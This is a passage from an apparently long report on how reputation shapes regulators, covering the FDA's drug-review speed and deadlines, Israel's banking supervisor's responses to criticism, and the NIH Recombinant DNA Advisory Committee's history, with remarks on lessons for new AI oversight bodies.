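Carpenter tested the idea in 2002 on drugs the agency reviewed between 1977 and 2000. He compared review times with the number and wealth of the patient groups for each disease, press coverage, attention in Congress and the companies' experience. Forrest and colleagues' summary reports that reviews were shorter where patient groups were richer and where the press paid more attention. Many small groups may have had less influence, possibly because they struggled to coordinate. The press and the prominence of the disease mattered more than elected officials did.

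A 2010 study by Carpenter and others, covering 1950 to 2006, found that the first drug for a condition got the fastest review and that review times lengthened for later ones. Media attention and the strength of patient groups helped explain how much they lengthened, while the companies' size, sales and past submissions did not. This is better evidence for the theory than large companies' advantage alone, because a captured agency would presumably favour companies with more money and experience.

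*Reputation and Power*, Carpenter's 2010 book based on archives, interviews and case studies, gives the fullest statement of the argument. He argues that the FDA's authority rests on its reputation as well as on law. Its officials try to appear rigorous, neutral and protective to all their audiences. They are most cautious when a drug is risky and the case is prominent. They also consult advisory committees of outside experts, whose votes do not bind the agency, partly because a committee's support makes a decision easier to defend.

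Press coverage also affects how the FDA polices drugs already on sale. Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2013), in *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement*, measured how long two enforcement divisions of its drug centre took to decide on warning letters, which tell a company that it is breaking the rules. Nearly all the criticism of these divisions was that they did too little to protect consumers. The divisions decided faster when coverage became more critical and more slowly when it became more favourable. The effect appeared only when the press was paying relatively close attention.

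This result is harder to explain by disease severity, because the work is enforcement and the comparison tracks the same two divisions as their press coverage changed. A scandal could still have caused both the bad headlines and more urgent cases. The slower pace after favourable coverage fits a reputational explanation particularly well, because there is no obvious reason why good headlines would make violations less urgent.

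### What Congress ordered: user fees and deadlines

Between 1980 and 1992 the FDA took about two and a half years on average to review and approve a new drug. *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* (Olson 2002) traces the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which sped up reviews, to growing complaints from AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies. Under the act, companies pay the agency fees to hire more reviewers, and in return it is supposed to decide faster. The target is six months for drugs of special therapeutic importance and, since 1997, ten months for most others.

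Outside pressure helped bring about the law, but Congress ordered the changes that followed. It made that order more explicit in 1997, when it rewrote the agency's mission to include reviewing research "promptly and efficiently", which made speed part of the charter.

Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Much of the improvement probably came from extra staff. In *Approval Times for New Drugs*, Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 extra employees. The amount of money seemed to matter much more than whether it came from industry. In a later study described by Forrest and colleagues, Olson estimated that user fees cut the average review time by 34 per cent, separately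 from any effect of extra resources. Together, the findings leave it unclear how much of the improvement came from staff and how much from deadlines, though Congress was responsible for both.

The deadlines made the FDA's reputation a source of pressure again. No law compels the agency to meet them, and in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) Carpenter says that the main consequence of missing one is criticism. Investors, financial analysts and patient groups all know the date and start to comment when it arrives. "This wasn't Congress's intent," he says. Congress had meant the deadlines to make the agency faster.

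In a March 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn then examined whether officials were rushing to meet deadlines at the expense of safety. According to Harvard News Office (2008), they found that drugs approved close to a deadline were more likely to leave the market for safety reasons or to need new labels. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter corrected them that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the original and corrected figures for withdrawals and "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label.

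| Drugs approved 1993–2005 | Severe safety problems, first version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the deadline (88 drugs in the corrected data) | 14% | 15% |
| At other times (226 drugs in the corrected data) | 3% | 5% |

The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few drugs can change the rates a great deal. The ratio between the two rates fell from almost five to three. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black box warnings but said the FDA's own records had also missed many.

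In the 2012 follow-up, Carpenter and colleagues used approvals from 1950 to 2008 to compare decisions before and after deadlines existed. Decisions clustered just before the new deadlines, and drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Data from advisory committees suggested that labels and risk-management plans may have received too little attention at the end of review. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. With cleaned data and more controls, they found no statistically significant link between time limits and safety. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had written to the journal about the first study, so the dispute remained largely between the same parties.

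The evidence that approvals pile up before deadlines is more convincing than the evidence that rushing causes harm. Reviewers may take all the available time on drugs whose safety already worries them, and those drugs would have more problems later even without a rush. Officials also hurried without statutory deadlines, apparently to raise the year's total of approvals. Davis and Abraham cite a congressional finding that 30 per cent of the innovative drugs approved from 1980 to 1985 were approved in December, as were more than half of those approved in 1985.

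### Disease severity, industry and deregulation

Disease severity is the simplest alternative explanation for the link between press coverage and faster review. A fatal disease with no treatment attracts reporters and donations to patient groups, but it also gives FDA doctors a good medical reason to hurry. The agency would probably have reviewed AZT quickly without any press coverage. Comparing drugs for the same disease only partly solves this problem, because the first drug usually meets a greater need than the fourth. The 2002 finding is therefore stronger evidence that prominent diseases got faster reviews than that prominence was the cause.

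Davis and Abraham make a broader challenge, arguing that industry and its allies in the Reagan administration had pushed the FDA towards faster reviews before AIDS activism emerged. In January 1981 the head of Reagan's health policy advisers warned that a "change of attitude" towards the industry was essential. In 1985 the agency rewrote its rules so that companies could submit summaries instead of a detailed report on most trial patients, which its managers expected to save six months per review. The president's Task Force on Regulatory Relief had asked for the work to be accelerated.

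The same task force prompted the Subpart E rules. In July 1988, three months before the demonstration, its head, Vice-President George Bush, urged the FDA to speed up drugs for AIDS and other life-threatening conditions. The manufacturers' association then persuaded the agency to include severely debilitating illnesses such as Alzheimer's disease and rheumatoid arthritis. The FDA had also planned to require companies to do further studies after approval, but dropped the plan when the industry objected.

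Europe provides the best evidence for this view. Britain, Sweden and Germany all sped up their drug reviews between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s after industry complained, with little or no sign that patients had campaigned for it. In Britain, the average review time fell from 154 working days in 1989 to 67 in 1993. This suggests that AIDS activists were not necessary for the general trend.

It is also hard to separate the influence of patients from that of industry. *Drug Money*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, describes how drug companies often fund the patient groups that attend FDA meetings. If this was already common before 2000, the wealth of patient groups in Carpenter's data may partly reflect company money. The evidence on companies' own influence is mixed. Olson found that larger and more research-intensive firms got faster reviews in the early 1990s, and that this advantage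 shrank after user fees began. Carpenter's studies found little or no such advantage.

Deregulation better explains why review became faster overall, given the European comparison and the task force's requests. Carpenter's theory better explains why some drugs moved faster than others under the same rules, which a general policy in favour of industry does not predict. But the evidence for this explanation comes from a small body of work. Forrest and colleagues attribute five of their 15 studies to Carpenter and three to Olson, often with overlapping data. Ten of the 15 mainly measure speed, and speed is a poor guide to whether a decision was right.

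### The agency in 2025 and 2026

The fear of approving a bad drug no longer seems to dominate FDA reviews as it did after thalidomide. In 2016 the director of the agency's drug centre overruled her scientific reviewers and approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, after an advisory committee had voted against it and patients had campaigned hard for it. In 2021 the agency approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease against its committee's advice. Patient pressure does not fully explain either decision. The director had also cited the financial danger to eteplirsen's manufacturer if she rejected the drug, and a congressional inquiry found that officials had worked too closely with the maker of aducanumab.

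The share of new drugs that went before an advisory committee fell from 59 per cent in 2011 to 6 per cent in 2021. This decline is puzzling if committees protect the agency's reputation. Forrest and colleagues raise the possibility that officials now see a public vote against a drug they want to approve as a bigger danger than going without a committee, but the figures alone are not enough to confirm this.

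The FDA's current leaders openly seek credit for speed. In *Who Buys the Spin — Hook, Line and Sinker?*, an episode of the agency's podcast, they welcome the first products in a national priority programme that aims to review drugs in one to two months, and call faster decisions "the holy grail of drug regulation". The comparable target under the user-fee system is six months. Kelsey's colleagues, by contrast, had learned from her medal that caution earned credit.

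Concern for reputation does not necessarily explain a change in FDA enforcement. On 9 September 2025 the FDA announced thousands of letters to drug companies about misleading advertisements, along with more than 100 cease-and-desist letters. *Drug Ad Crackdown Demonstrates Aggressive Stance*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, attributes the action to a presidential memorandum. On that account the FDA was following an order, although Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan's work would also lead one to expect a burst of letters after bad press.

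Alan Minsk, a lawyer quoted in AGG's *Alan Minsk Discusses Surge in Drug Ad Enforcement in Law360*, suggested that the advertising office might be trying "to flex its muscles" and show that layoffs had not weakened it. Concern for its reputation could explain some of the publicity, and perhaps why the work continued. The agency had issued another 17 letters about misleading promotions by 22 June 2026, according to AGG's *Alan Minsk Quoted in Law360 Discussing FDA Enforcement so Far in 2026* (2026).

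### The five questions

Review became faster overall mostly because the White House urged it and Congress later required it by statute. The unevenness of review is a stronger candidate for drift. Carpenter found, in data covering more than two decades, that the FDA favoured diseases with rich patient groups or heavy press coverage, which no president or Congress had told it to do. This would count as drift only to the extent that publicity, rather than medical need, produced the pattern.

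| Question | Before the 1992 user-fee law | After it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the founding text set the body up to do? | Keep unsafe drugs off the market and, from 1962, ineffective ones | The same, with prompt review added to its mission in 1997 |
| What did it later do? | Reviewed most drugs slowly, but moved fast on AZT and relaxed its rules for grave diseases | Reviewed drugs faster, with many decisions just before deadlines |
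| Which audience wanted the change? | Drug companies, then AIDS patients as well | Companies, patient groups and investors |
| Did anyone with authority order it? | In part: the White House pressed for faster rules, but did not ask for prominent diseases to come first | Yes: Congress set up the fees and deadlines, though it did not intend decisions to bunch before them |
| Which rival explanation fits? | Deregulation, and the severity of AIDS | More staff, and pressure from industry |

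## Israel's banking supervisor and the European Food Safety Authority: responses to public criticism

Most of the evidence that reputation affects the speed of drug review comes from the FDA, an unusually famous agency. Three political scientists, Moshe Maor, Sharon Gilad and Pazit Ben-Nun Bloom, looked for similar effects at Israel's banking supervisor, which is little known outside the country. It is a department of the central bank, the Bank of Israel, and regulates commercial banks. Other researchers have done the same for European agencies, including the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA).

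### One supervisor, several reputations

The Israeli supervisor has a vague charter. The post is based on a 1941 banking ordinance, but no statute defines the department's goals, according to Shainin (2013), in *מחאה ציבורית ואסטרטגיות של ניהול מוניטין*, a Hebrew master's thesis on public protest and reputation management. In its own documents, the Bank of Israel ranks the stability of the banking system above fairness to customers and competition between banks.

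The department's reputation was strongest on stability, and it improved further when Israel's banks came through the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 almost unharmed. Its work on consumer protection was much less admired. In 2007 a parliamentary inquiry into bank fees found that the department had given too much weight to stability and only partial attention to customers. The inquiry recommended moving consumer protection to another unit of the Bank or to a new regulator. The department also had a poor reputation on competition, but that was mainly the antitrust authority's responsibility.

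These differences make the supervisor a useful test, because a single department's size, its legal status and the habits of the national press cannot explain why it answers criticism on some subjects and ignores it on others.

### When the supervisor replied and when it stayed silent

Maor, Gilad and Bloom (2013), in *Organizational reputation, regulatory talk, and strategic silence*, collected publicly expressed opinions about Israel's banking supervisor from 1998 to mid-2009 and found that it responded in 19 per cent of cases. It tended to stay silent about stability, where its reputation was strong, and about competition, which was largely outside its remit. It was more likely to answer criticism of its work on consumer protection.

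Shainin used a similar method for June 2009 to June 2013. She searched the online archive of *Globes*, a business newspaper, for the supervisor's title and discarded articles that only reported facts, which left 173 articles. She counted an opinion whenever a journalist or someone quoted in an article judged the supervisor's work, and counted two if the same person commented on two subjects. She classified all 225 opinions by subject, tone and where the speaker had voiced them. She counted an opinion as answered if the same article contained a response from the supervisor, even one given elsewhere, such as in a parliamentary debate.

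To check her judgement, Shainin compared 151 of her classifications with Gilad's for the same period. She measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.91, which is respectable, although Gilad was her thesis adviser and had helped to develop the theory.

The pattern resembled the earlier one. The supervisor answered 8 per cent of opinions about stability and roughly 30 per cent of those about consumer protection. Shainin found that, after controlling for tone, setting and the amount of press coverage, the odds of a reply were 3.4 times higher for consumer protection than for miscellaneous topics.

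Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom (2015), in *Organizational Reputation, the Content of Public Allegations, and Regulatory Communication*, used data from 1996 to 2012 to estimate how likely Israel's banking supervisor was to give each of several kinds of response, not just whether it replied. When critics accused the supervisor of being too lenient, it was more likely to admit that a problem existed, but it mostly blamed someone else. When they accused it of regulating too much, it tended to deny the charge.

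A reputation for weakness is probably more dangerous to a banking supervisor than a reputation for strictness, because its job is to restrain banks. When the supervisor is accused of lax regulation, admitting a problem shows that it is alert, and blaming others limits the damage to its reputation. But such accusations may also be more likely to follow a visible failure, which the supervisor could hardly deny. If so, the facts behind the accusation would explain the response just as well as concern for reputation does.

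Silence is harder to interpret because it may mean that an agency feels safe, as the Israeli studies suggest, or that it feels under attack. In *Taking Stock*, Maor treats silence as a deliberate way to avoid attention, which requires an agency to centralise its dealings with the press, write rules about when to say nothing and make sure that staff obey them. He also warns that politicians may have pressed an agency to keep quiet. Braun and Düsterhöft cite case studies of central banks that used silence to defend themselves against politicisation.

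Research on larger central banks also finds that officials choose what to talk about based on their institution's reputation. Moschella and Pinto (2019), in *Central banks' communication as reputation management*, found that the US Federal Reserve talked less about inflation and economic activity, where its reputation was established, when it was more worried about having to reverse a policy. It talked more about credit easing and the regulation of system-wide risk, where its reputation was weak or new.

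Bank of England policymakers spoke more about social groups and people's everyday experience when the public thought they were performing poorly, according to King's College London's *Central bank shifts tone when reputation is threatened, study finds*. When the economy did worse, their language became more technical. This comparison is useful because bad results and bad publicity often occur together, and most studies cannot separate officials' responses to each.

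### The 2011 protests: more replies, much the same regulation

In July 2011 protesters put up tents on Rothschild Boulevard in Tel Aviv, and hundreds of thousands of Israelis later demonstrated against the cost of living. Many Israelis saw banking as one more industry controlled by a small elite, though banks were not the main target. Shainin compared the supervisor's conduct before and after 3 September, the day of the "march of the million". She examined the supervisor's replies in the press and the 247 circulars and letters in which it gave banks official instructions.

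| | Before the protest's peak (27 months) | After it (about 22 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions in the press that the supervisor answered | 15 of 132 (11%) | 29 of 93 (31%) |
| Replies addressed directly to the article | 3 | 13 |
| Circulars and letters to banks, per month | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Share of circulars and letters about consumer protection | 20% | 15% |

The supervisor replied much more often, and in more detail, but regulated in much the same way. The small rise in circulars and letters was not statistically significant, even when Shainin added 12 drafts the supervisor had published for comment, which brought the later rate to 5.6 a month.

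The thesis gives inconsistent counts of the opinions before and after the protest. Its breakdown by tone implies 116 before and 109 after. With those counts, the response rate would still have doubled, from 13 to 27 per cent.

The protest may not have caused the extra replies directly. As newspapers turned to other subjects, coverage of the supervisor fell from an average of about 37 articles a month to 18. Once Shainin took this drop into account, the protest had no separate effect, and each additional article in a month lowered the odds of a reply by about 8 per cent. By contrast, earlier studies, including the one by Maor and colleagues, had found that agencies respond less when the press pays them less attention.

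Shainin suggests that the supervisor may have taken the falling coverage as a sign that the public no longer saw it as part of the solution, and feared losing powers to another body. She also notes that the remaining coverage had become more negative. Either explanation could be right, but she offered both after seeing a result she had not expected.

She argues that regulation did not change because a bank's collapse would damage the supervisor's reputation far more than high fees would. The supervisor therefore dealt with complaints about fees through the press and kept its regulatory effort on stability. Press responses also need only a decision by senior officials, whereas new rules need the cooperation of more junior specialists and take longer.

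The study may have ended too early to catch a slower change. In December 2011 the finance minister and the governor of the Bank set up a team, chaired by the supervisor, to increase competition in banking. It delivered its final report in March 2013, three months before the data end. One draft from the later period proposed a uniform charge for repaying a mortgage early, whereas previous policy had relied on telling customers what they would pay. If more such rules followed from the team's report, they would be closer to ordered change than to drift, because a minister had helped set up the team.

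A lack of legal power does not seem to have held the supervisor back before that. In July 2012 Ehud Peled, head of the Israel Consumer Council, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank could already have done everything the team recommended. Peled was a critic arguing a case, but the 2007 inquiry had also faulted the supervisor's priorities. The department had long emphasized stability, and the protest changed its statements about customers more than its treatment of them.

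### Changes in scientific and other output

A scientific agency under attack might change its findings or how it presents them, as well as its public statements. Rimkutė's 2018 article on risk regulation examined how reputational threats affect an agency's scientific output. In her later review, she cites it alongside the Israeli banking studies as evidence that agencies respond most firmly to threats aimed at their weak points. She also cites it when describing how agencies may stress the moral side of their work, such as protecting people and the environment from hazards. During the glyphosate dispute, EFSA instead defended itself publicly by appealing to technical standards and correct procedure.

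A scientific conclusion is harder to attribute to concern for reputation than a press statement is. Suppose EFSA lowered its safe dose for a chemical after a hostile press campaign. Fear of criticism might explain the decision, but so might new toxicology findings that had prompted the campaign. A convincing test would compare chemicals that had similar evidence but drew different amounts of criticism, or two agencies that assessed the same evidence under different amounts of pressure.

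EU agencies' descriptions of their own work are easier to track over time. Rimkutė and Madalina Busuioc found that these agencies still talk mainly about their technical quality and results, but have gradually begun to stress other qualities too. They call the agencies "tentative political entrepreneurs".

*Responsive Change*, a 2016 article by Maor and Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, examines how reputational threats affect an agency's output. Maor cites it and Rimkutė's article among the studies finding that concern for reputation affects agencies' policy, regulatory and scientific outputs. Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan's earlier research on FDA warning letters also measured the agency's work rather than its statements. These findings do not necessarily conflict with Shainin's. Officials can speed up a pending case within weeks, but redirecting a whole programme of rules takes much longer, and she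 followed the supervisor for less than two years.

### Symbols and branding

An agency can also try to improve its image without changing its work or answering its critics. Saar Alon-Barkat and Sharon Gilad tested this in a survey experiment published in 2017. *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power* (Bertelli and Busuioc, 2020) reports their finding that seeing familiar symbols improved citizens' attitudes towards public organisations and could make up for their experience of poor performance.

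This finding has only limited relevance to AI bodies that governments have renamed. The symbols in the experiment worked because people already knew them, whereas renaming a body discards a familiar symbol. A renamed body may therefore lose some goodwill at first, unless the old name had become a burden. The result also concerns ordinary citizens, while ministers, AI companies and researchers deal with such a body directly and can judge it by more than its name.

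The experiment measured people's opinions of an organisation, so it cannot show whether a renamed body has changed its work, but it does show why a government might expect some benefit from rebranding a body without reforming it.

### Does a strong reputation weaken political control?

Bertelli and Busuioc argue that a strong reputation weakens the two main ways politicians control an agency. Politicians can write procedures into the law that gives the agency its powers, or they can check its work afterwards through monitoring, hearings and penalties.

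The argument starts from legislators' incentives. They mostly wait for complaints instead of routinely inspecting every agency, because oversight takes time and wins votes only when voters care about the problem. An admired agency attracts fewer complaints, and a politician who attacks it risks offending its supporters. The agency can also use those supporters to change what politicians want. A new majority may then accept a policy that the original lawmakers would have rejected, so the agency moves away from its mandate without anyone in power objecting.

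The Financial Services Authority, Britain's former banking regulator, is their main example of an undeserved reputation. Before the financial crisis, the government, the industry and foreign regulators admired its approach of setting broad principles for banks. The crisis revealed that the regulator had badly underestimated the risks banks were taking, and the government later abolished it. Shainin cites research in which Gilad traced how the regulator shifted its attention from financial stability to consumer protection and back.

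The British case makes the Israeli supervisor's silence on stability more worrying. Israeli politicians investigated bank fees, where the supervisor's reputation was weak, and the supervisor answered critics mostly on similar subjects. If this is typical, the work for which an agency is most admired may receive the least scrutiny. Israel's banks did well in the crisis, so the supervisor probably deserved its reputation on stability, but few people outside a regulator can tell in advance whether such a reputation is deserved.

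Susan Moffitt's more systematic research on the FDA found that the agency takes its riskiest drugs to public advisory committees, and that these drugs are more likely to have safety problems later. Yet Congress was less likely to summon the FDA to a hearing about a drug if the agency had consulted a committee. Bertelli and Busuioc read this as a sign that public consultation can protect an agency from oversight. Congress may also have had less to ask because the committee had already discussed the risks in public.

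Scholars with a more favourable view, including Daniel Carpenter, reply that reputation restrains an agency as well as freeing it. An agency that depends on many audiences cannot ignore them, and politicians who defer to it may do so because it has persuaded them its policy is better. Some agencies volunteer for more scrutiny than the law requires. Overseers with too much to check can use an agency's reputation as a rough guide to where problems are likely.

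Bertelli and Busuioc accept that reputation can serve democracy if it is accurate and if the agency's audiences resemble the electorate. They think the second condition is seldom met, because a diverse mix of companies, campaigners and professionals may still not represent the electorate. The disagreement is therefore partly about whom an agency should answer to. People who think it should answer to elected politicians will worry more about reputation than those who think it should answer to the people it affects. Bertelli and Busuioc's argument is theoretical. They do not test how often strong reputations weaken oversight, but they call for research on it.

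### Coding choices, older agencies and the focus on talk

The Israeli results depend on how researchers classify criticism. When builders complained that limits on mortgages prevented young couples from buying homes, Shainin put the complaint under miscellaneous subjects, because it concerned people as home buyers, not as bank customers. When the Bank's governor defended such limits as protecting banks, she put his comments under stability. Another coder might have treated both as consumer protection. With only 44 replies in the sample, a few such decisions could change the rates noticeably.

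Journalists affect the data too. The odds of a reply were about 12 times higher when someone had voiced the opinion in an interview or at a press conference, though this estimate is very imprecise (plausible range 2 to 64). Jan Boon and colleagues argue that the way the media work can interfere with the signals agencies try to send. Maor responds that agencies plan their communication, as shown by how they vary it by subject and accusation. Both can be true, since an editor may cut a reply that an agency planned.

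Most of these studies also concern established agencies that knew where their reputations were strong, whereas a new AI body has no track record. Maor reports that the Israeli supervisor also tended to respond in areas where its reputation was still developing, which suggests that a young body might answer criticism on almost every subject. But a small office inside a ministry may have no press staff of its own, or may need a minister's permission to speak.

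The researchers have also measured regulators' public statements far more often than their actions, partly because newspapers and speeches are easy to collect. Shainin's count of circulars left out telephone calls, private letters and informal meetings, through which a supervisor can put considerable pressure on a bank. Maor lists the relationship between what regulators say and what they do as a subject for future research.

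## The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee: from laboratory safety to public debate on gene therapy

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) is the closest historical case to a young AI oversight body. In 1974 the US government asked a group of experts for advice on a new technology whose dangers nobody could yet measure, and many of the people best qualified to judge it also wanted to use it. The committee was part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. It lasted 45 years and is best known for reviewing gene therapy, which its first charter did not mention.

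Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources, such as a human gene and a ring of bacterial DNA. A cell that takes it in can copy it along with its own DNA and may start to make a new protein, such as human insulin.

### Asilomar and the laboratory guidelines

Some biologists feared that an altered microbe might escape from a laboratory and spread disease, possibly cancer. In July 1974 a group of them, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments and NIH to set up an advisory committee. NIH did so on 7 October. Under its charter, the committee was to advise on a programme to assess the biological and ecological hazards of recombinant DNA, on ways to stop the molecules spreading, and on guidelines for researchers. The charter did not mention ethics, the treatment of patients or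 public debate.

In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, among them 52 scientists from abroad, 16 representatives of the press and four lawyers. They agreed that most of the postponed work could resume if the precautions matched the risk of each experiment. Laboratories could contain the organisms physically and also use weakened strains that would struggle to survive outside. A few experiments seemed too dangerous to attempt. The committee held its first meeting immediately afterwards and adopted the Asilomar recommendations as temporary rules.

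Writing permanent rules took more than a year. The committee's first full draft drew many letters, most of which called it too lax. By December 1975 members had three versions, which they compared line by line, voting on each item. NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) notes that some officials wanted formal regulations. NIH instead made the guidelines a condition of funding. An institution that took NIH money for any recombinant DNA research had to follow them in all such research and set up a local biosafety committee.

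The first members were all scientists. In 1976 two environmental groups petitioned for public hearings, and members of Congress proposed bills that would have turned the guidelines into law, extended them to private companies or set up a national commission. None of the bills passed. In the late 1970s NIH added public members to the committee, including ethicists and theologians. The Institute of Medicine credits Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, with proposing that nonscientists fill a third of the seats. It dates his proposal to the committee's creation, but he became director only in July 1975. Scientists kept their majority, so the change resembles the formal co-optation that Selznick found at the TVA.

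Years of laboratory work without a serious accident then reduced the fear of escaped microbes, and NIH relaxed its containment rules. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021) says the committee's work was "in some ways winding down" by 1982.

### From microbes to patients

People outside NIH were already worried about using the technology for gene therapy. In 1980 religious leaders appealed to President Carter for public oversight of genetic engineering, and a presidential commission on medical ethics took up the subject. That year Martin Cline, a UCLA researcher, put genetically modified cells into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* reports that an ethics board had rejected his plan. NIH later barred him from its funding.

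The commission's 1982 report, *Splicing Life*, was fairly reassuring. It compared gene therapy on a patient's ordinary body cells to a bone-marrow transplant. It also suggested that the committee might review proposals to put recombinant DNA into people. Al Gore, then a congressman, held three days of hearings on human genetic engineering that November.

The committee agreed in April 1983 to help NIH respond. A working group recommended that it take on the new role, and NIH published the plan for comment in January 1984. The committee endorsed it in February. In April James Wyngaarden, who had succeeded Fredrickson as director, told the committee to go ahead.

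NIH then appointed a new 15-member group to do the first reviews. Seven members were laboratory scientists or clinicians, and the other eight were ethicists, lawyers and policy experts. The chair, LeRoy Walters, was an ethicist. By now the public members had real influence, at least on this subject.

The group wrote a document called "Points to Consider", with more than 100 questions about the science and ethics of a proposed trial. On 1 April 1985, three members used their lunch break to draft a passage on germline changes, which alter reproductive cells and so pass to a patient's children. In the version NIH published in August, the committee declined to consider proposals for germline changes "at present". Walters and colleagues explain that the group wanted to create a safe haven for treatments that would affect only the patient. The policy stayed in place, with small wording changes,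 until 2019.

The group had its questions ready years before anyone submitted a trial. But the FDA had also claimed authority over gene therapy in 1984, and unlike the committee, it had statutory power over new drugs. Their overlap later became the main argument against the committee.

### How one review worked

The first application, from Steven Rosenberg's team at NIH, was for a gene-marking study, in which researchers would insert a gene into cells to track them in cancer patients, not to treat the disease. The committee split when it voted in 1988. *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, an account from the applicants' side, reports that Wyngaarden sent the proposal back in October because he wanted unanimity. The team supplied more data, and on 9 December the committee approved the study 13–0, with one abstention. The Institute of Medicine attributes the delay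 to the researchers, who had been reluctant to release safety data because they feared it would hurt their chances of publication.

In January 1989 the activist Jeremy Rifkin announced at a committee meeting that he was suing to stop the study, arguing that its review had been inadequate. Many disabled people had come to support him. NIH settled the lawsuit, and the team treated its first patient on 22 May. The first approved attempt at actual gene therapy, on a child with a severe immune disorder, followed in 1990.

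At that time every trial went through the specialist group and then the full committee before the NIH director decided. By 2013 the procedure was more selective:

1. The researcher sent NIH the protocol, meaning the detailed plan of the trial, with answers to the "Points to Consider".
2. An NIH office sent the committee's members a summary. Each said whether the trial raised questions that deserved public discussion, such as a new way of delivering genes into cells.
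3. The researcher learned the result within 15 days. The rules required at least three members to ask for a public review, though in practice the office looked for five. The NIH director or another federal agency could also request one.
4. If the committee chose the trial, members sent written questions, and the researcher answered them in writing before the meeting.
5. At one of the quarterly open meetings, the researcher spoke for 15 to 20 minutes and answered questions.
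6. The committee sent its findings to the researcher, and a similar letter to the local ethics board and biosafety committee.

By then nobody had to follow the committee's recommendations, but the local bodies often relied on them and the FDA took them into account.

### Why the meetings were open

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 required the committee to announce its meetings, hold them in public and let outsiders take part. None of the other bodies that reviewed gene therapy worked this way. The FDA normally could not even disclose that it was considering a particular trial, and local boards met in private.

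Scientists could learn at the meetings about problems in other teams' trials and avoid repeating them. The public could hear researchers defend their plans and object, as Rifkin's supporters did. Companies benefited from public confidence in gene therapy, and many private institutions submitted protocols voluntarily, but the extra review took time and exposed companies' plans to competitors. In 1996, when NIH asked for views on ending the committee's approval power, 11 comments from industry supported the idea and none opposed it.

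NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) records the director's concern that some people often took the committee's approval on safety grounds as a scientific endorsement of early trials, some of which were badly designed. Neither its charter nor NIH had given the committee the job of certifying good science.

### The loss of the approval role

Applications multiplied in the early 1990s, and many were similar. NIH merged the specialist group into the main committee in 1992 and allowed written reviews of single-patient protocols in 1993. In 1994 it created a faster route for familiar, low-risk trials. In 1995 the committee agreed to exempt trials that involved no new delivery method or disease, leaving them entirely to the FDA.

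NIH director Harold Varmus appointed outside experts to review the committee. In NIH's *Executive Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1995), they advised the committee to stop examining every trial, because the law already required the FDA to do so. But they wanted public review to continue for unfamiliar cases, and they opposed moving the committee to the FDA because several of the committee's policy functions lay outside the FDA's mission.

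On 8 July 1996 Varmus went further and proposed replacing the committee with a smaller panel of six to ten people and a series of policy conferences. NIH received 71 comments, of which 41 opposed abolishing the committee, 20 supported it and ten did not address the question.

| Who commented | For abolition | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 5 | 15 |
| Industry | 8 | 4 |
| Current and former committee members | 3 | 10 |
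| Ethicists | 1 | 5 |
| Patient groups | 0 | 6 |
| Consumer groups | 0 | 4 |

These are only some of the categories. The full breakdown adds up to more than 61, so NIH evidently counted some comments under more than one.

Many opponents argued that a new panel would lack the committee's standing. Several thought the replacement might fail to attract good experts without the old committee's "historic credibility". By Selznick's test of expendability, the committee had become an institution, because NIH had offered a leaner panel to do similar work and most of those who wrote in wanted to keep the existing committee.

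In November Varmus agreed to keep the committee but cut its membership from 25 to 15. The committee lost its power to approve trials in 1997. It would still discuss unusual trials in public, because critics had pointed out that the FDA did not routinely consider moral questions. Five past and present committee members opposed giving up approval, and four favoured it.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

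In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial run by James Wilson's group at the University of Pennsylvania. Investigators found conflicts of interest among the researchers and failures in the reporting of serious side effects. They also criticised how the FDA had shared information with NIH and the committee. Many teams running gene therapy trials had sent the required reports of side effects to the FDA but not to NIH.

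Congress held hearings again but passed no law. In 2000 NIH moved the committee's review before the local boards' reviews so that the boards could use its advice. In 2004 NIH and the FDA opened a public database of trials and their side effects. A subgroup of the committee later met every quarter to look for patterns in safety reports across trials, which no single hospital could easily have done.

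The committee did not regain its power to approve trials, however, and it discussed a shrinking share of them in public. That share fell from 100 per cent in 1992 to 37 per cent in 2002 and 20 per cent in 2012, according to NIH figures cited by the Institute of Medicine. A news item carried by the Center for Genetics and Society reported that 50 to 100 protocols arrived each year, so 20 per cent meant 10 to 20 public reviews a year.

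### The end of protocol review

NIH next asked the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the US National Academies, whether the committee still needed to review individual trials. The main finding of the institute's December 2013 report was that most gene therapy research was no longer novel or controversial enough to need the extra review, which might be slowing science down (Medical Xpress, *New IOM report assesses oversight of clinical gene transfer protocols*, 2013). The institute also asked NIH to consider a similar process for risky new technologies in any field of research on humans.

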